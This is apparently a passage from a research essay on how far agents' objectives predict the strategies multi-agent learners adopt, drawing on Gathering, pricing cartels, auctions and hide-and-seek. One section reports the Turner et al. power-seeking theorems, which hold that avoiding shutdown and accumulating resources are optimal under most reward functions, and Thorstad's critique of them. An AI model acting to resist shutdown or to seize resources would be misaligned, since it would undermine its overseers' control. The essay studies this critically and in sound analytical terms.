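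Memory of rivals' moves matters mainly for reciprocity and enforced cartels. Bidders in first-price auctions kept their bids low without remembering any earlier auction. More patient agents tagged each other more in Gathering and earned higher profits in the pricing game, but patience made little difference to traders that had stopped placing aggressive orders after bad luck.

The number of players matters in a similar way. Adding firms lowered the profit index in the pricing game, yet tagging was common among twelve agents in the common-pool harvest. Agents can keep prices high only if the others also hold back, whereas an agent can remove a rival on its own.

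### Do most objectives favour keeping options open?

According to one argument, behaviour of this broad kind can be predicted from almost any objective, because many different goals favour the same intermediate steps. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that wants apples and an agent that wants to win a race both do better if they remain active and have resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, attribute to Omohundro (2008), Bostrom and Russell the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals.

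Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for a single agent in a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − d)/d × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where d is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as d approaches 1.

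Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms. The left room leads only to state L, while the right room leads to either A or B, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. For a very patient agent, only the final state's reward matters, so going left is optimal only if L has the 3. That happens in two cases, and going right is optimal in the other four. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

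The general theorem compares two actions, a and b. It holds at every discount factor under these conditions:

- The futures available after a include a copy of those available after b. Swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn every future after b into one of the futures after a.
- From the current state, the agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by taking one of those actions or an equivalent one.

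Then a is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as b is. A related result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward has looser conditions, because it compares only the states or cycles in which an agent could settle. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for such an agent under most reward functions.

This supports a general expectation that agents will try to keep operating, but it is much weaker grounds for expecting sabotage. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

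The theorem also holds the environment fixed and varies the reward, whereas the Gathering experiments did the opposite. An apple was worth 1 at every setting, yet agents tagged each other often at some settings and rarely at others. Counting reward functions does not explain that difference. Once the reward is known, it is more useful to work out what it favours.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

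The main criticism is that the theorem describes optimal policies under an assumed set of reward functions rather than trained agents. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, that agents cannot observe the full state in most real tasks, and that designers are more likely to choose some rewards than others.

Thorstad (2026) develops the last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if those two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more harmful rearrangements without making any of them likely. The theorem counts rearrangements but doesn't model how training produces an agent's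 values.

Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on the way a problem is divided into states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions now favour going there. Similarly, if the left room in the two-room example leads to three final states instead of one, three of the five final states are on the left, so going left is optimal for three-fifths of the rearrangements. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

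In one respect, the learning agents in these experiments are easier to predict than the agents Thorstad has in mind. He points out that people want money but seldom rob banks, because they also value other things. A Gathering agent receives reward only for apples, so nothing in its objective counts against tagging. But his point about training still applies. In hide-and-seek, the incentive to lock the ramps was the same in every run, but agents trained on small batches never learned to do it.

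The reply to this criticism is that the result does not depend on perfect optimality. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a broad class of decision-makers tends to move towards states with more options, provided their objectives can be adjusted across a family of goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

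This answers the objection about optimality better than the one about likelihood. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms to carry over to the later theorems, and *The Veto Variable* reports that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. So the theorems make it unsurprising that some agents defended territories or locked away ramps, but they don't predict which agents would do so or explain why bidders without memory settled on low bids.

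### What equilibrium analysis leaves open

Game theory can use more of what the experimenters know, including the rules and the other agents' incentives. It has predicted the direction of effects well. It predicts that a cartel is harder to sustain when firms are less patient or more numerous, and the profit index fell in both cases. It also predicts that agents will stop giving chips if everyone knows when the game will end, and the agents in Gifting did stop when they had no contracts.

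The objectives alone are much less successful at predicting levels, such as how high a cartel's price will be. The folk theorem allows many equilibria in a repeated game. In the pricing game, suppose both firms charge the same price and threaten to return to the competitive price, 1.47, forever if either cuts. At the agents' discount factor of 0.95, the demand formula implies that this threat can sustain any of the 13 available prices above the competitive one. At the highest, 1.97, a firm that cuts its price gains at most about 0.09 once and then loses about 0.12 in every later period. An analyst who knew the objectives exactly still could not have told from them whether the agents would settle on the competitive price or on one of the 13 higher ones.

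Working out which equilibrium the players will reach is called equilibrium selection. Stag Hunt is the simplest case in which it matters. Two players who cooperate get 4 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Suppose a player expects its partner to cooperate with probability x:

- Cooperating pays 4x on average.
- Defecting pays 3x + (1 − x), which is 2x + 1.

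Cooperating is better only if x, the probability that the other learner cooperates, is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and two learners that start by choosing between the two actions at random are exactly at the 1/2 threshold. Chance outcomes in a few early rounds can therefore determine which equilibrium they reach.

One proposed rule is that players will reach the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone. Garcia Segura and colleagues' results from training language models are evidence against relying on it. In their Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners each received only about a third of the payoff that a shaper and its opponent each received.

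Learners may also settle on strategies that aren't an equilibrium. Prices in the first-price auctions averaged about 0.24, far below the bids of 0.90 or 0.95 at which neither bidder could gain by changing its bid. KataGo became superhuman at Go but was still vulnerable to an attacking strategy that amateurs can defeat.

Payoffs also don't show how hard a strategy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, but larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents should default to the behaviour that needs less coordination, which is peaceful collecting in a situation like Gathering and hunting alone in one like Wolfpack. This prediction is usable, but it is based on the difficulty of the task rather than the agents' objectives.

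### How one strategy creates the next problem

Any analysis of the starting position may also be incomplete. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary version of Go with only one player, who places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge with stones, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

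Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has to learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out through a long sequence of small actions.
2. When it succeeds, the best reply available to its opponents changes.
3. The opponents must then learn to carry out a new strategy, which changes the problem facing the first agent.

The agents therefore meet new situations even if they always take the action they currently think is best, because the other agents keep changing what that action leads to. The paper calls this "exploration by exploitation". The resulting sequence of problems, an autocurriculum, depends on what each side happens to learn, so the reward alone is not enough to predict it.

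This doesn't guarantee that new strategies will keep appearing. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the same few problems can keep recurring. Agents that forget how to beat old strategies can also become vulnerable to them later, so successful self-play systems usually train against a varied set of past opponents. According to the paper, competition should approach a Nash equilibrium in games with few possible strategies. Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play seems able to keep finding new ones. AlphaGo Zero, for example, rediscovered several standard human opening patterns and later replaced some with its own variations.

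A group can stop its members from overharvesting by punishing those who take too much, but this can create a new problem, because each member would prefer to leave the punishing to somebody else. The taggers in the common-pool harvest avoided this problem because tagging got them more apples, but a group whose members gained nothing from punishing would still have to solve it.

Hide-and-seek fits the argument well. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* takes the term "autocurricula" from the 2019 paper, and the last two stages of play surprised the researchers. Those strategies may still have been predictable, since someone who closely examined the simulator's movement rules might have thought of box surfing.

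Agents went through all six stages whether they shared one set of network parameters or each had its own, although they needed more games with separate parameters. Running the experiment once can therefore help predict a similar run, even when the objectives alone could not.

### The same reward with different results

The best evidence that objectives are not enough comes from experiments that kept the reward function and changed something else:

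| Game | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Larger network | More tagging |
| Hide-and-seek | Batches of 16,000 or fewer instead of at least 32,000 | No ramp defence |
| Prisoner's dilemma | LOLA instead of ordinary learning | Tit-for-tat instead of defection |
| First-price auction | Agents update their estimates for every bid, not only the one they made | Bids close to the competitive level |
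| Pricing with language models | Training against a cheater instead of tit-for-tat | Matching a rival's cuts instead of ignoring them |

But the pricing models also provide evidence that the objective affects the strategy. Tran and Yu kept the tit-for-tat rival and changed how much weight the model's objective gave to later profit. A model trained with a discount factor of 0.9 learned to hold its price near the monopoly level, while one trained only on current profit undercut its rival down to the competitive price. Against the cheater, a model trained only on current profit also ended up near the competitive price.

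The objective therefore has a large effect, but the learned strategy also depends on the training rival. Valuing future profit gave the model an incentive to respond to its rival's behaviour, and the rival determined which response it learned. Predicting the full result would have required knowing both the objective and the rival.

### Ways to make better forecasts

Some forecasts are possible before training if the analyst models the learning process as well as the incentives. A common starting point is the replicator equation, which describes how a behaviour spreads when it does better than the alternatives. Leibo and colleagues cite work by Börgers and Sarin (1997) that connects it to reinforcement learning. If x is the probability that each of two similar learners cooperates, the equation is

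dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting)

In Stag Hunt, the difference in payoffs is 4x − (2x + 1), or 2x − 1. Learners that start at 0.6 move towards full cooperation, and learners that start at 0.4 move towards full defection, so the equation predicts which equilibrium they will reach if their starting point is known. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the difference is always −1, so cooperation declines from any mixed starting point.

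That second prediction can fail when the equation doesn't match the algorithm. Q-learners without memory, for example, can spend long periods cooperating in the same prisoner's dilemma, through the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described. Equations of this kind are also easiest to use in games with few actions. They describe average behaviour, so they can't be used to predict what two learners will do if they start at exactly 0.5 in Stag Hunt, where chance determines the outcome.

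Empirical payoff matrices can handle larger games, but they only compare policies that researchers already have. A matrix containing only peaceful and aggressive Gathering policies can't reveal a strategy that nobody has trained yet. The Policy Space Response Oracles method partly addresses this. It finds an equilibrium among the policies in the matrix, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium, adds it to the matrix and repeats. This can discover missing strategies, but only through more training.

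For language models, researchers can also measure how often a model tries a strategy before any reward reinforces it. Tran and Yu's models almost never tried the price war that would have deterred the cheater, and learned it only when the researchers forced it into training. So if a model rarely tries a profitable strategy, training may miss it, although a longer run could still find it.

Deviation tests are run after the agents are trained. They can predict whether a high price will survive an attempt to cheat, which can't be judged from the price alone. But the result may apply only to the situation tested. When Tran and Yu first held both firms at a price of 2.00 for eight periods, a 10 percent cut was profitable in all but one of the ordinarily trained pairs they tested. Without the hold, the same cut had been unprofitable in some of those pairs.

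Publishing a forecast before training and scoring it afterwards would test all these methods more strictly. This literature has few, if any, such forecasts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes something related for language-model agents inside a company. Before each action, every agent would write a one-sentence forecast of what the others will do, and the system would compare these forecasts with what happened across many simulated scenarios. In the paper's example, an inventory agent wrongly expects the pricing agent to lower prices to increase demand.

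That procedure would test how well the agents predict one another, not how well researchers predict the agents. Researchers could adapt it by writing down, before training, which strategies they expect, how often they expect them and which changes to the game should make them disappear. For hide-and-seek, they might have listed the first four stages and missed the last two.

### Why published surprises are a poor measure

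Researchers are more likely to write about a result that surprises them, which makes objectives look like worse predictors of strategies than they are. Suppose 10 of 100 experiments produce surprising results. If researchers publish eight of those and nine of the other 90, nearly half of the published results are surprising, compared with a tenth of all results.

Dharna and colleagues say they chose the 26 anecdotes in their collection, 16 of them newly documented, because the behaviour was unexpected. They mostly left out staged demonstrations that test whether a system will manipulate or coerce people. The collection is good evidence that surprises occur in many areas of machine learning, but it can't show how often they occur.

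Selection can also happen within a paper. One striking manoeuvre in a drone race is easier to show than hundreds of ordinary laps, and the best of ten training runs gives a better score than a typical one. Experiments that report every run are more useful for forecasting. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings, so they could report both the average profit and how often their agents reached an equilibrium. Tran and Yu found enforced cartels in four of nine runs, which gives a far less precise estimate of how often they form but includes the five runs that didn't produce one.
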